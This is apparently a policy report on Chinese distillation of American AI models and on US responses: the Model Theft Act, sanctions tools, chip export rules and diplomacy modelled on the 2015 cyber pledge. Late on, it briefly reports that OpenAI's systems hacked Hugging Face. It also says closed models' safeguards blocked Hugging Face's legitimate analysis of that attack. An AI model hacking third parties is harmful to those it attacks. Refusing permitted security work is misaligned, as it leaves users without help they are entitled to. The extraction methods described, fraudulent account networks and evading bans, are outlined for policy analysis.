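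Huxiu's *“对抗性蒸馏”成新风险，美国拟立法打击AI“薅羊毛”* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, points out that trade-secret law requires proof of a link between the copied answers and the rival's abilities, which is hard to establish. Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of running 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through 25,000 fraudulent accounts in six weeks. Each account averaged about 27 exchanges a day, which is normal for a busy professional, but it is implausible that 25,000 coordinated accounts all belonged to such users. The pattern is good evidence that someone was collecting answers on a large scale, but it doesn't show what Alibaba's model learned from them.

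*White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) notes that American developers built their own models largely by collecting other people's work from the internet, and that critics and several lawsuits accuse them of taking it without consent or payment. A developer that argues in court that training on other people's text is lawful will find it harder to argue that training on its model's text is theft, though this is not a defence for a company that lied to get an account.

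A company that signs up to use an AI model under its own name and trains on the answers has probably only broken a contract. Criminal charges are plausible if the company used thousands of false identities, kept returning after bans and extracted hidden reasoning, though nobody appears to have tested this in court. Maldonado, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports a new law because existing computer-fraud and trade-secret law is probably inadequate against state-linked copying on an industrial scale.

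### The Model Theft Act

Maldonado wants to fix the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), H.R. 8283, which Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, both Michigan Republicans, introduced on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 a week later. The bill would require the government to find out which foreign entities engage in distillation, name them publicly and consider sanctions. It would not make distillation a crime, and none of these steps requires a trial.

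The central term is "model extraction attack". In the introduced text, it means extracting a closed-source model's capabilities without authorisation, "to replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model", where "such querying" does at least one of the following:

- gets around technical, contractual or other access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions
- uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials
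- violates terms that specifically prohibit using the model's outputs to build or improve another model

Officials may infer the purpose from circumstances such as the volume and timing of queries, a focus on particular abilities, coordination between accounts, and whether the queries coincided with the development of another model. Nobody would have to prove what the student model learned. The bill also covers foreign "fraudulent account network providers", which knowingly supply accounts to entities that the developer's location rules exclude. The resellers known as transfer stations would fit this description well.

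| Step | Who acts | Verb | Deadline after enactment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess who has carried out attacks or supplied accounts | Secretary of State, with the agencies that set export policy | "shall complete" | 180 days |
| Report the findings to two congressional committees | Secretary of Commerce | "shall submit" | 210 days, then yearly for three years |
| Publish best practices for defence | Secretary of Commerce | "shall publish" | 210 days |
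| Maintain and publish a list of attackers | Secretary of State | "shall" | None |
| Decide whether to add attackers to the Entity List | The committee that manages the list, by majority vote | "shall make a determination" | 210 days |
| Freeze attackers' property under IEEPA | President, through the Secretary of State | "may" | None |

The bill requires the government to find and name attackers, but not to punish them. The committee must vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to whom exports need a licence, but it can vote no. The president could freeze their property under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), but doesn't have to. Under the 2023 law used against Ding's company, by contrast, the president has to impose penalties on an identified entity. A president may have good reasons to want the choice, such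 as bargaining with Beijing, but it leaves developers with no guarantee that anyone will be punished for an attack.

The public list would also be shorter than its name suggests, because it covers only attacks "in the past year". If Congress passed the bill in January 2027 and the State Department took the full 180 days, the first list would go back only to about July 2026. According to the dates in the September advisory, the campaigns by DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun had all ended by then.

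#### Does it cover stolen weights?

The introduced text may not cover a thief who copies the weight file. Its definition refers to "such querying" without mentioning any querying earlier. Read literally, the definition requires an attack to involve sending queries to the model, and someone who copies a file from a server sends none. That person may also have no plan to improve "another AI model", since they can just run the one they stole.

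Other evidence suggests a broader meaning. The bill's opening statement lists model weights and architectures among the things that foreign entities acquire through extraction attacks. Huizenga used similar terms for the target when he spoke to a Michigan radio station, according to WIRX's *Huizenga legislation seeks to prevent theft of AI technology from US firms*, but in the same interview he called it "model extraction, or distillation". Distillation almost never yields weights. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues did recover one layer of two small OpenAI models by querying them, and the companies they had warned then made such attacks harder.

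The committee's version may be wider. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a cost estimate of that version, describes its targets as foreign entities that "illicitly access technical characteristics" of American models. "Access" would naturally include a break-in, and the introduced bill counts weights among a model's technical characteristics. But the budget office's description still requires that the purpose be to replicate, develop, train or improve another model, so a thief who only ran the stolen weights might still escape punishment. The description is also a paraphrase, so a drafter would need to check the committee's exact wording. Congress could remove the doubt by replacing "such querying" with "such access" and adding unauthorised use of the original model to the list of purposes.

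#### Whom does the Entity List vote cover?

The Entity List clause also has an odd defect, because the introduced text requires a vote only on entities that officials identify through later, "routine" assessments, which cover attacks after the first assessment is finished. If the State Department took all 180 days over the first assessment, the committee would have to vote by day 210 on attacks from the 30 days after it. The committee would not have to vote on earlier attacks, including every campaign in the September advisory.

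This is probably a drafting mistake, because the clause on freezing property covers attackers identified by either kind of assessment. The committee that maintains the list could still add past attackers under its existing rules, but the bill wouldn't require it to decide whether to add them. The budget office's summary states that "any foreign entities" that illicitly access American models "would be subject to" export controls and sanctions. This suggests that the congressional committee may have closed the gap, though the wording could be a simplification. If it is accurate, the president may also have lost some discretion.

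#### Costs, objections and prospects

The budget office estimated the cost at about $35 million from 2026 to 2031, or roughly $7 million a year, if Congress provides the money. This would pay for five full-time employees and online platforms for collecting and sharing signs of attacks. The office expected the sanctions and export controls to affect very few additional people and companies. Five people is a small team to support investigations of companies that use tens of thousands of accounts, although the intelligence agencies would presumably do much of the work themselves.

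Supporters expect more from the bill. FDD Action's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), an endorsement by an advocacy group that favours a hard line on China, argues that distillation lets Chinese companies get around export controls on chips by copying abilities they lack the computing power to develop. The group believes sanctions would make companies lose more from such attacks than they gain. It also praises the bill for protecting authorised distillation.

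Maldonado's main objection is that the definition depends too much on terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies, change often and may forbid harmless conduct. Maldonado would define the offence as intentional account fraud combined with systematic extraction. The objection is strong because the bill treats any foreign person who carries out an attack as an "entity of concern", whatever their country. A Canadian student who broke a chatbot's terms to train a small model could technically qualify, and a developer could widen the reach of federal sanctions by rewriting its terms. A definition based on fraud would miss a company that distilled openly under its own name, but the developer could close that company's account.

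Maldonado also wants a public summary of the evidence behind each name on the list, since the government would probably rely on what AI companies tell it. The September advisory's inconsistent dates show why this matters. The third proposal is to explicitly protect open-source development, academic research and security testing. The exclusion for authorised distillation, which FDD Action points to, only partly addresses this concern, because it covers only training that the model's owner permits, and a researcher testing a model for faults may not have permission. Finally, Maldonado wants the government to explain how its own work with AI fits the standard. The Pentagon is trying to buy models without usage restrictions, and commercial models refuse many military requests, so its staff may be tempted to use training to get around the refusals.

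The full House has not passed the bill, although Huxiu's article reports that it has. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging its passage on 15 November. Congress often passes measures like this one as part of the annual defence bill. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, reported that by mid-October the House had passed its version of that bill for fiscal 2027 and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. The Model Theft Act does not appear to be in either version. If Congress does not pass the Act before the session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

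A milder bill followed in October, offering guidance and meetings with industry instead of sanctions. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reported that members of both parties want the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's standards body, to help companies counter distillation.

### What the executive has done

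The administration doesn't need the Model Theft Act to punish those who take models. It had promised in NSTM-4 to "explore a range of measures" against foreign distillers. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, whose office issued the memorandum, wrote on X that the Beijing company Moonshot AI had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop its own Kimi K3. He said Moonshot did this through an internal platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection. He also claimed that Moonshot had trained models on Nvidia GB300 servers that were either newly acquired or accessed through Thailand.

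Kratsios did not explain how the government knew. The dates allow little time for what he alleged. Apart from three days in June, customers could use Fable only from 1 July, so Moonshot had less than four weeks of ordinary access before Kratsios's post, and K3 was already public by then. Developers usually train a large model for months and add distilled answers late, so Fable could have improved K3's final training but could hardly have been the basis for the whole model. The September advisory made a broader and more plausible accusation, that Moonshot had been querying eighteen American models since mid-2025.

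K3's release did not lead to sanctions, although Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that it had compressed a year of unresolved policy debate into one news cycle. By mid-October, after two months of concern about a possible Entity List action against Chinese developers of open models, Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the government had not taken one. Hansen was still calling for one a month later. The government does not appear to have frozen any company's property over distillation either. Zhou cites comments by David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, suggesting that companies' own technical defences might reduce the need for the government to step in.

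| Tool | Effect on the target | Must the government use it? | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Exporters need a licence for American goods, software and technology | No | Seven companies in November 2026, over chips; none over distillation |
| IEEPA on its own | Property frozen, dealings with Americans prohibited | No | None over distillation |
| Protecting American Intellectual Property Act | At least five penalties from a list, which can include a property freeze under IEEPA | Yes, once the president names the entity in a report | Operation Zero and the entities linked to Ding |
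| Model Theft Act | A public list, a vote on the Entity List and possible property freezes | Only the list and the vote | Not law |

Adding a distiller to the Entity List would limit what it could buy, but might not stop it from distilling. The Commerce Department has traditionally not treated the use of software over the internet as an export, so a listed company might still be able to query an American model. The order of 12 June against Anthropic, which cut off foreign users, suggests that the department may now take a broader view of what counts as an export. A property freeze would go further, because it would bar American companies from selling the target cloud services or accounts.

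The president must declare a national emergency before using IEEPA. A 2015 order on malicious hacking already declared one, and it covers significant theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. The government could therefore freeze the property of a company that hacked a developer and took its weights. To use the same order against a distiller, the government would have to take a position on whether distillation is theft of a trade secret.

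The Commerce Department has been using the Entity List against a different problem, the diversion of advanced chips. In late November it added the Singapore company Megaspeed and six other firms in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users, but did not claim that any diversion had taken place. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments make these decisions, with the Treasury joining them where appropriate. If they can list a company because of a risk, the public evidence against Moonshot or DeepSeek should be more than enough to list them, so the administration seems to be choosing not to.

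### The chip rule of November 2026

On 19 November the Commerce Department put into effect a rule on remote access to advanced chips. Companies now need a licence to send such chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", the department's measure of a chip's speed and precision. That equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far fewer than a frontier developer uses to train a model. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

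The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. The department is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule.

The department's press release, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing chip restrictions through data centres in third countries, not as a response to distillation. It doesn't mention model theft. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported the rule in the same terms. Still, a distiller needs chips to train its student model, and Kratsios had linked distillation to chip access by accusing Moonshot of using servers through Thailand.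 The rule also partly fills the gap Uren found in NSTM-4, which left out chip restrictions.

The rule is a small step backwards on stolen weights. It formally removes 4E091, the export classification for closed model weights, which the department created in the diffusion rule of January 2025, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Nobody was enforcing the diffusion rule any more, so the removal changes little in practice, but the department can no longer revive the classification at short notice.

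### Refusing to buy Chinese models

Some members of Congress want to stop the US government from buying from Chinese developers. On 1 October 2026, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Nick LaLota, a Republican, introduced the China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) in the House. Zhou reports that it would prohibit federal agencies from using or buying AI models developed by "foreign entities of concern", or software built on those models, with some exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. The White House budget office would have 60 days to write the rules.

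Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would impose a similar ban on the Pentagon. Zhou lists ten developers from it, including five of the six that the September advisory accuses of distillation. The list omits the sixth, StepFun, and includes Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Xiaomi and 01.ai, which the advisory does not accuse. The ban therefore depends more on where a model comes from than on whether its developer copied anyone. A Chinese company that stopped distilling would still be on the list, so the ban gives it no reason to stop.

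The Senate text also covers "derivative models", including those substantially derived from a restricted model through distillation. An American contractor that had trained its software on Qwen's answers could therefore lose its Pentagon business. To enforce this, the Pentagon would have to show that one model was trained on another's answers. American developers face the same problem when they accuse Chinese developers of distillation.

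## Promises between governments not to steal

Sanctions and purchasing bans put pressure on companies. A government can also ask another government to promise that it will not steal, or that it will stop people on its territory from stealing. The United States obtained such a promise from China in 2015 about hacking for trade secrets. The history of that promise is the best available evidence of what a similar one could do for AI developers.

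### The 2015 undertaking

On 25 September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced at the White House that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal intellectual property, including "trade secrets or other confidential business information". The clause, quoted in Conventus Law (2015), applies only to theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors", so it did not rule out ordinary espionage, such as hacking the other country's defence ministry for military purposes.

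The two governments also agreed on a way to handle complaints. According to the White House fact sheet excerpted in Akin Gump's *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain*, each would respond promptly when the other asked for information about malicious hacking, and would help investigate it as far as its own laws allowed. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit* explains that senior officials would meet twice a year to review how quickly and well each side responded. The deal was a political statement rather than a treaty, and it included no inspections or agreed penalties.

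*The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), the American Presidency Project's transcript of the announcement, shows how much the word "knowingly" limited the promise. Obama said Xi had told him that he could not guarantee the behaviour of all 1.3 billion people in China. Obama accepted this and asked only that China not sponsor theft, and that it help enforce the law when it learned of private thieves.

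A threat of sanctions preceded the promise. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with hacking, and that August it charged a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, over the theft of designs for American military aircraft. In April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing the government to freeze hackers' property. By the end of August, newspapers were reporting that officials were preparing sanctions against Chinese companies. About a week before Xi arrived, Obama told American business leaders that the coming measures would show this was "not just a matter of us being mildly upset". Beijing therefore knew which legal power Washington would use, roughly whom it would target, and that it might act soon. After the deal, Obama said at the news conference that he could still impose sanctions for past as well as future hacking.

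### The fall in intrusions

FireEye, an American security company, published the best-known measurement of what followed, *Redline Drawn* (2016). The company reviewed the activity of 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. It found 262 cases between early 2013 and mid-2016 in which one of these groups had broken into a victim's network, 182 of them in the United States and 80 in 25 other countries.

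Analysts counted more than 70 active intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). An intrusion that lasted several months was counted in each of them. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) put the fall at 90 per cent in two years and reported that security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its promise.

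FireEye's data could not really settle that question, because the company could see only the networks it monitored or investigated, and it counted break-ins rather than thefts. In April and May 2016, for example, three groups got into four firms connected with semiconductor manufacturing, but FireEye did not see them take anything. At an American technology company, another group collected files on navigation software, probably to send them out of the network. Navigation software is useful to an army as well as to a competitor, and FireEye acknowledged that this kind of spying is hard to classify without knowing who uses the data. If the files went to the army, the theft may not have broken the promise.

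### Why they fell

The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents announced the promise, so the promise cannot have started it. *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds* (Sanger, 2016) reported that American intelligence officials largely agreed with FireEye on this. FireEye attributed the decline to American pressure, public exposure of Chinese hacking and Xi's reforms of the armed forces.

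The timing fits American pressure quite well, because the charges against the five officers came just before the decline. Exposure alone fits less well, because intrusions were still above 70 a month fourteen months after FireEye's well-known February 2013 report on an army hacking unit. Xi also had his own reasons to rein in the hackers. He was bringing cyber operations under central control and cracking down on officials who used state resources for private ends, which could have included officers who stole secrets for companies on the side. These reforms overlapped with the American measures, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects.

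The hackers may also have become harder to detect. FireEye described the remaining threat as "more focused, calculated, and still successful", and it knew of one group that had replaced its tools after a report exposed them. If hackers switched to quieter methods, a security company would record fewer attacks even if the actual number had not fallen.

FireEye saw a further dip just before Xi's visit and thought Beijing might have arranged it to avoid bad publicity. If so, China's leaders could reduce at least some of the hacking when they had a reason to. The 2015 promise may have prolonged a decline that was already under way, but the evidence does not support crediting it with the 90 per cent drop.

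### How the promise broke down

In October 2015 another American security company, CrowdStrike, said that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into American technology and pharmaceutical companies, beginning the day after the announcement. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that China was still hacking to obtain American companies' secrets. That November Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement, but that attacks had dropped dramatically since 2015.

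The most detailed accusation came in December 2018, when the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with a hacking campaign against companies that run other firms' computer systems. Prosecutors said the men had worked with a regional bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, and American officials said the campaign violated the 2015 promise. China denied the accusations. The campaign had begun around 2014, more than four years before prosecutors publicly tied it to the state.

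In an earlier case, in November 2017, the Justice Department charged three men connected with Boyusec, a security firm in Guangzhou, with hacking companies including Trimble, an American maker of satellite navigation equipment. One of the thefts from Trimble took place in January 2016, less than four months after Beijing's promise. Private researchers had already linked Boyusec to the Ministry of State Security, but the indictment did not mention the Chinese government, so the charges were not evidence that Beijing had broken its promise.

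The United States eventually penalized China with the tariffs that President Trump imposed in 2018. Their legal basis included the Trade Representative's findings on hacking, but also findings on forced technology transfer, licensing rules and investment, so Beijing could not have escaped the tariffs just by stopping its hacking.

### Would the same promise protect AI models?

The 2015 wording would cover some thefts from AI developers and miss others.

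| Conduct | Does the 2015 wording cover it? |
|---|---|
| State hackers copy a weight file and give it to a company | Yes |
| State hackers copy a weight file for the army or an intelligence service | Probably not, because the aim is not to help a company compete |
| Private hackers copy a weight file and officials ignore it | Only if ignoring it counts as "knowingly" supporting it |
| A foreign government recruits an employee who passes on know-how | Doubtful, because there may be no hacking |
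| A company distils a model through fraudulent accounts | Probably not, unless its government knowingly supports it and distillation counts as theft |

The limit on intent is a larger problem for model weights than it was for most trade secrets in 2015. The same frontier model can write software for a bank and look for flaws in an enemy's networks, so a government that stole one could plausibly say it did so for national security. Negotiators could close this gap by banning governments from stealing weights for any purpose, but that ban would also bind American intelligence agencies. NSPM-11 makes foreign AI a priority for those agencies, so they would probably want to keep the option of copying a dangerous, unreleased Chinese model.

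Promises between governments are hard to apply to distillation, mainly because companies carry it out. Even if the Chinese government knew about the campaigns, as US agencies think likely, it may not have supported them. To show that it did, the US government would need evidence such as an order, a payment or a shared computing facility, and might have to reveal how it got that evidence.

Obama's request that China act against private thieves once it learned of them is a more useful precedent for dealing with distillation. The United States could give Beijing a list of the resellers that supply fraudulent accounts, then check three months later whether they were still in business. Nobody would have to prove what officials had known beforehand. But in 2015 each country promised to help only as far as its own laws allowed. Hacking into a server to copy weights is a crime in both countries,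 but China regards distillation as legitimate, and American courts have not decided whether it is illegal. A new agreement would have to name the conduct it prohibits, such as opening accounts under false identities.

### The diplomacy of 2026

The American government began its diplomatic effort on Friday 24 April, the day after the White House issued NSTM-4, its memorandum on distillation. The State Department sent a cable telling its diplomats around the world to raise "concerns over adversaries' extraction and distillation of US AI models" with their foreign counterparts, according to a Reuters story carried by GMA Network. The department also separately requested that a demarche, a formal diplomatic message, be delivered in Beijing. Its wording is not public.

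Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* reported that the cable's stated purpose was to warn of the risks of using models distilled from American ones and to "lay the groundwork for potential follow-up". This is closer to a warning for potential customers than to a request for promises. Besides no longer using the models, other governments could help disrupt the distillers' intermediaries outside China, and Just Security points out that the United States will need this help from its allies. The Model Theft Act would require the executive branch to write a strategy for getting it.

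The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* set out the two sides' aims before Trump met Xi in Beijing in mid-May. The United States wanted China to stop distilling its models, smuggling its chips and adapting its open models for military use. China wanted looser technology controls and the removal of more than 1,000 Chinese firms from American trade blacklists.

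The summit's public results had little to do with this. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) covers aircraft, soybeans, beef, rare earths and two new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI. The leaders did agree to hold a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reported that these would be the first talks on AI between the two governments under Trump, and that officials planned to discuss the tensions caused by competition as well as the risks of frontier models.

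In July, Asia Times (2026) expected intellectual property protection to be near the top of the agenda for Xi's return visit. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York for trade talks. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, contains only one sentence about AI, with no details. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that, despite American accusations of theft, the two sides had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

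The Washington summit, which began on 24 September, led to an agreement to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer as saying there were "no specific new AI developments". ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists technology competition among the questions the meeting left unresolved. Officials may have discussed theft in private, but neither summit appears to have produced a public promise about it.

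The incident channel would be awkward to use for complaints about theft, because a developer that found a Chinese intruder on its servers would not want its government to tell Beijing how much it knew. The channel could be more useful if criminals stole a model that was very good at hacking, since both countries would have reason to find it quickly.

Larger groups of countries have not filled the gap. In November 2015 the G20, which includes China, adopted wording on commercial hacking very similar to the Obama-Xi promise, and the G7 did the same in 2016. The G7 does not appear to have agreed on any text about AI model theft in 2026, and such a text would not bind China, which is not a member. The G20 would be a better forum for a promise that includes China, and the United States is hosting its summit in December 2026.

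### China's response

China rejects the accusations and also argues that distillation is not wrong. In April its embassy in Washington called the White House's claims "baseless allegations" and said that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights". After the September advisory, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). Mao attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". She also said she had not read the specific reports (Global Times, *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*, 2026).

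In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), China's commerce ministry calls distillation "a common practice for mutual learning among AI models" and "a neutral technical means" that American companies also use. It accuses Washington of "double standards" because some American firms have disclosed that they distilled Chinese models.

The ministry has a point about distillation in general, as even NSTM-4 acknowledges. But the American complaint is about false identities, proxies and evading bans, which the ministry's statement does not address. Its comparison with American firms is also weak where those firms used models that Chinese developers had published for anyone to download and build on.

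The ministry had offered a more factual defence in July, after American officials reportedly considered sanctions. It said that Chinese models had come out around the same time as the leading American ones, and that some led the world in certain fields, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). A model released alongside an American one is unlikely to be mainly a copy of it, but it could still have learned from earlier American models, as the September advisory alleges.

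The ministry called the threatened sanctions "AI hegemony" and said China would take all necessary measures against actions that substantially harmed its interests. In September it said more bluntly that if the United States acts against Chinese AI companies "under the pretext of targeting distillation", China "will surely take resolute countermeasures". It did not specify the countermeasures, but restricting exports of critical minerals is an obvious possibility, since the White House counted China's promise to address rare earth shortages among the main gains of the May summit.

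In the same September statement, the ministry said that China was willing to hold "constructive and professional discussions" with the United States on the basis of equality. A promise that condemned distillation itself would contradict Beijing's public statements. Beijing might more easily accept a promise by both governments to act against fraudulent accounts, because it could do so without admitting that its companies had stolen anything. Just Security suggests also seeking commitments from the Chinese developers to stop their campaigns and abandon their account networks. Washington could then hold back sanctions. The article calls for these commitments to be "verifiable" but does not explain how to verify them.

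## Choosing between a firm pledge and an open-ended one

The US government can offer to hold back sanctions only while it can still choose whether to impose them, so anyone drafting a pledge has to decide how much of that choice to give up. Suppose the pledge covers foreign companies that copy an American AI model. If it says the government "will freeze the company's property within 90 days", it commits the government to an outcome. If it says the government "will decide within 90 days whether to freeze the company's property, and publish its reasons", it commits the government only to a procedure. Saying that the government "may take appropriate measures" doesn't commit it to do anything.

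### Why a government might bind itself

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain by giving up options. Suppose a Chinese developer has distilled an American model and published the result. Sanctions won't take the copy out of circulation, and they may upset trade talks and hurt American customers, so the government may well prefer to do nothing. The developer can foresee this, so it has little reason to fear a threat that depends on what the government will want later. If Congress has already made sanctions compulsory, the government's later preferences matter much less.

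A firm pledge works only if the other side knows about it and the government cannot easily escape it. A classified instruction cannot deter people who haven't seen it, and a memorandum that a president can easily cancel is a weak commitment. A firm pledge is also dangerous when the opponent has made one too. China's commerce ministry has publicly promised countermeasures if the United States punishes its companies over distillation. If both governments made their responses automatic, a finding against a single company could start a trade conflict that neither wanted.

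The political scientist James Fearon, in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), distinguished two ways for a leader to show that a threat is serious. A leader can tie their hands, by making a public threat that would be politically damaging to abandon, or sink costs, by spending money in advance that a bluffer would not spend. A president who announced that Moonshot would go on the Entity List on 1 March unless it closed its false accounts would be tying their hands. Hiring fifty investigators before there was a case to investigate would be sinking costs. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, but they run a greater risk of war because it is harder to back down from a public threat.

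For AI theft, sinking costs looks better than it does in Fearon's model, which treats the money purely as a signal, because the investigators it pays for also catch copiers. Tying hands looks worse, because it requires an audience that will punish the leader for backing down. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard examined several international crises in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) and found that leaders usually avoid unambiguous threats, and that the public cares more about the policy than about whether it matches earlier words. Few voters follow distillation, so the audience for a broken promise would be some members of Congress and a handful of AI companies.

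Firmness also has several components. In *The Concept of Legalization*, Kenneth Abbott, Robert Keohane and colleagues (2000) graded international agreements by obligation (whether the parties are legally bound), precision (how exactly the text defines the required conduct) and delegation (how far the parties let someone else interpret and apply it). The three can vary separately, in domestic pledges as well as international ones. "The government shall hold model thieves accountable" creates an obligation, but is so imprecise that almost any response would satisfy it. "The Commerce Secretary may list any company that opens 1,000 accounts under false names" is precise but creates no obligation. A law that let an independent panel decide who had stolen a model would delegate the most sensitive judgement and leave the president little control over when the panel released its findings.

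In a companion article, *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), Abbott and Duncan Snidal argued that looser commitments suit problems that the parties do not yet understand well, because the parties can learn before fixing the rules. This argument supports looser commitments on distillation more than on weight theft. Copiers keep changing how they reach a model and what they extract from it, so a precise definition of distillation may soon be out of date. A definition of weight theft as copying a weight file from someone else's server will still be accurate in ten years.

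### Reasons officials have given for restraint

The administration does not appear to have explained publicly why it has not sanctioned anyone over distillation. Officials and advisers have given two reasons for caution: to protect open AI development and to let companies defend themselves.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, distinguished legitimate distillation from theft in July, around the time he accused Moonshot. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes him as saying that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation, while covert copying on an industrial scale is unacceptable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that when Chinese firms crossed the line into theft, sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table". Bessent's statement is open-ended because he promised only that these penalties would be an option.

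Companies that use open-weight models were lobbying hard in the same weeks. In a letter published on 24 July, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Palantir, urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The signatories call distillation a widely used technique, but accept that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models raise legitimate concerns", which they want governments to address through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks". The letter does not mention China. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, although both sell mostly closed models, and that Anthropic did not.

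Smaller companies were blunter. Nearly 200 American startups, writing through a new group called the Little Tech Association, asked President Trump, Kratsios and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick not to cut off Chinese open-weight models. The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* quotes the founder Suhail Doshi predicting that a ban would make hundreds of companies "instantly die" and force the rest to pay Anthropic. The association's director asked for "a scalpel rather than a sledgehammer". A White House official called reports of a ban "baseless speculation".

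US companies' dependence on Chinese models is real, though hard to measure. A letter of 29 July from Senator Cotton's office cites an estimate that nearly 80 per cent of US startups build on Chinese models. That seems too high, since a similar figure that the venture capitalist Martin Casado gave in 2025 covered only startups that used open models, a minority of all startups. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) gives a better illustration. When OpenAI's systems hacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran Z.AI's open GLM 5.2 on its own machines and did in hours what would usually take days.

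All this is a good argument against banning Chinese models but a much weaker one against punishing a company for fraud. Fedasiuk separates the two, pointing out that nobody can unrelease open weights, so sanctions would serve to deter the next campaign. The effect on American users would also depend on the penalty. The Entity List restricts what Americans may send to a company, so American firms could generally go on using weights they had already downloaded. A property freeze under IEEPA would create more doubt, and Just Security warns that it would raise hard questions for American firms that have built products on Chinese models under permissive licences. IEEPA exempts "informational materials", but no court appears to have decided whether that covers model weights.

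David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, argues that calling Chinese open models tainted by theft would put a "dagger through the heart" of American open-source development, because American companies build on those models (ChinaTechNews.com, *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*, 2026). If Sacks is right, even a duty to name copiers publicly would do some harm. A report that named a company and described its false accounts, without judging its models, would do less harm. Anthropic's position is milder than Sacks suggests. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 27 July that the company opposed a blanket ban and favoured controls based on a model's capability and risk of misuse, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls*.

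The case for relying on companies' own defences also comes mainly from Sacks, who has long held this view. After DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, he predicted in Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race* that American companies would act against distillation "over the next few months" and that this would "definitely slow down some of these copycat models". When asked in July 2026 whether distillation was a technical or a policy problem, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman similarly told Axios that it was "definitely a technical issue".

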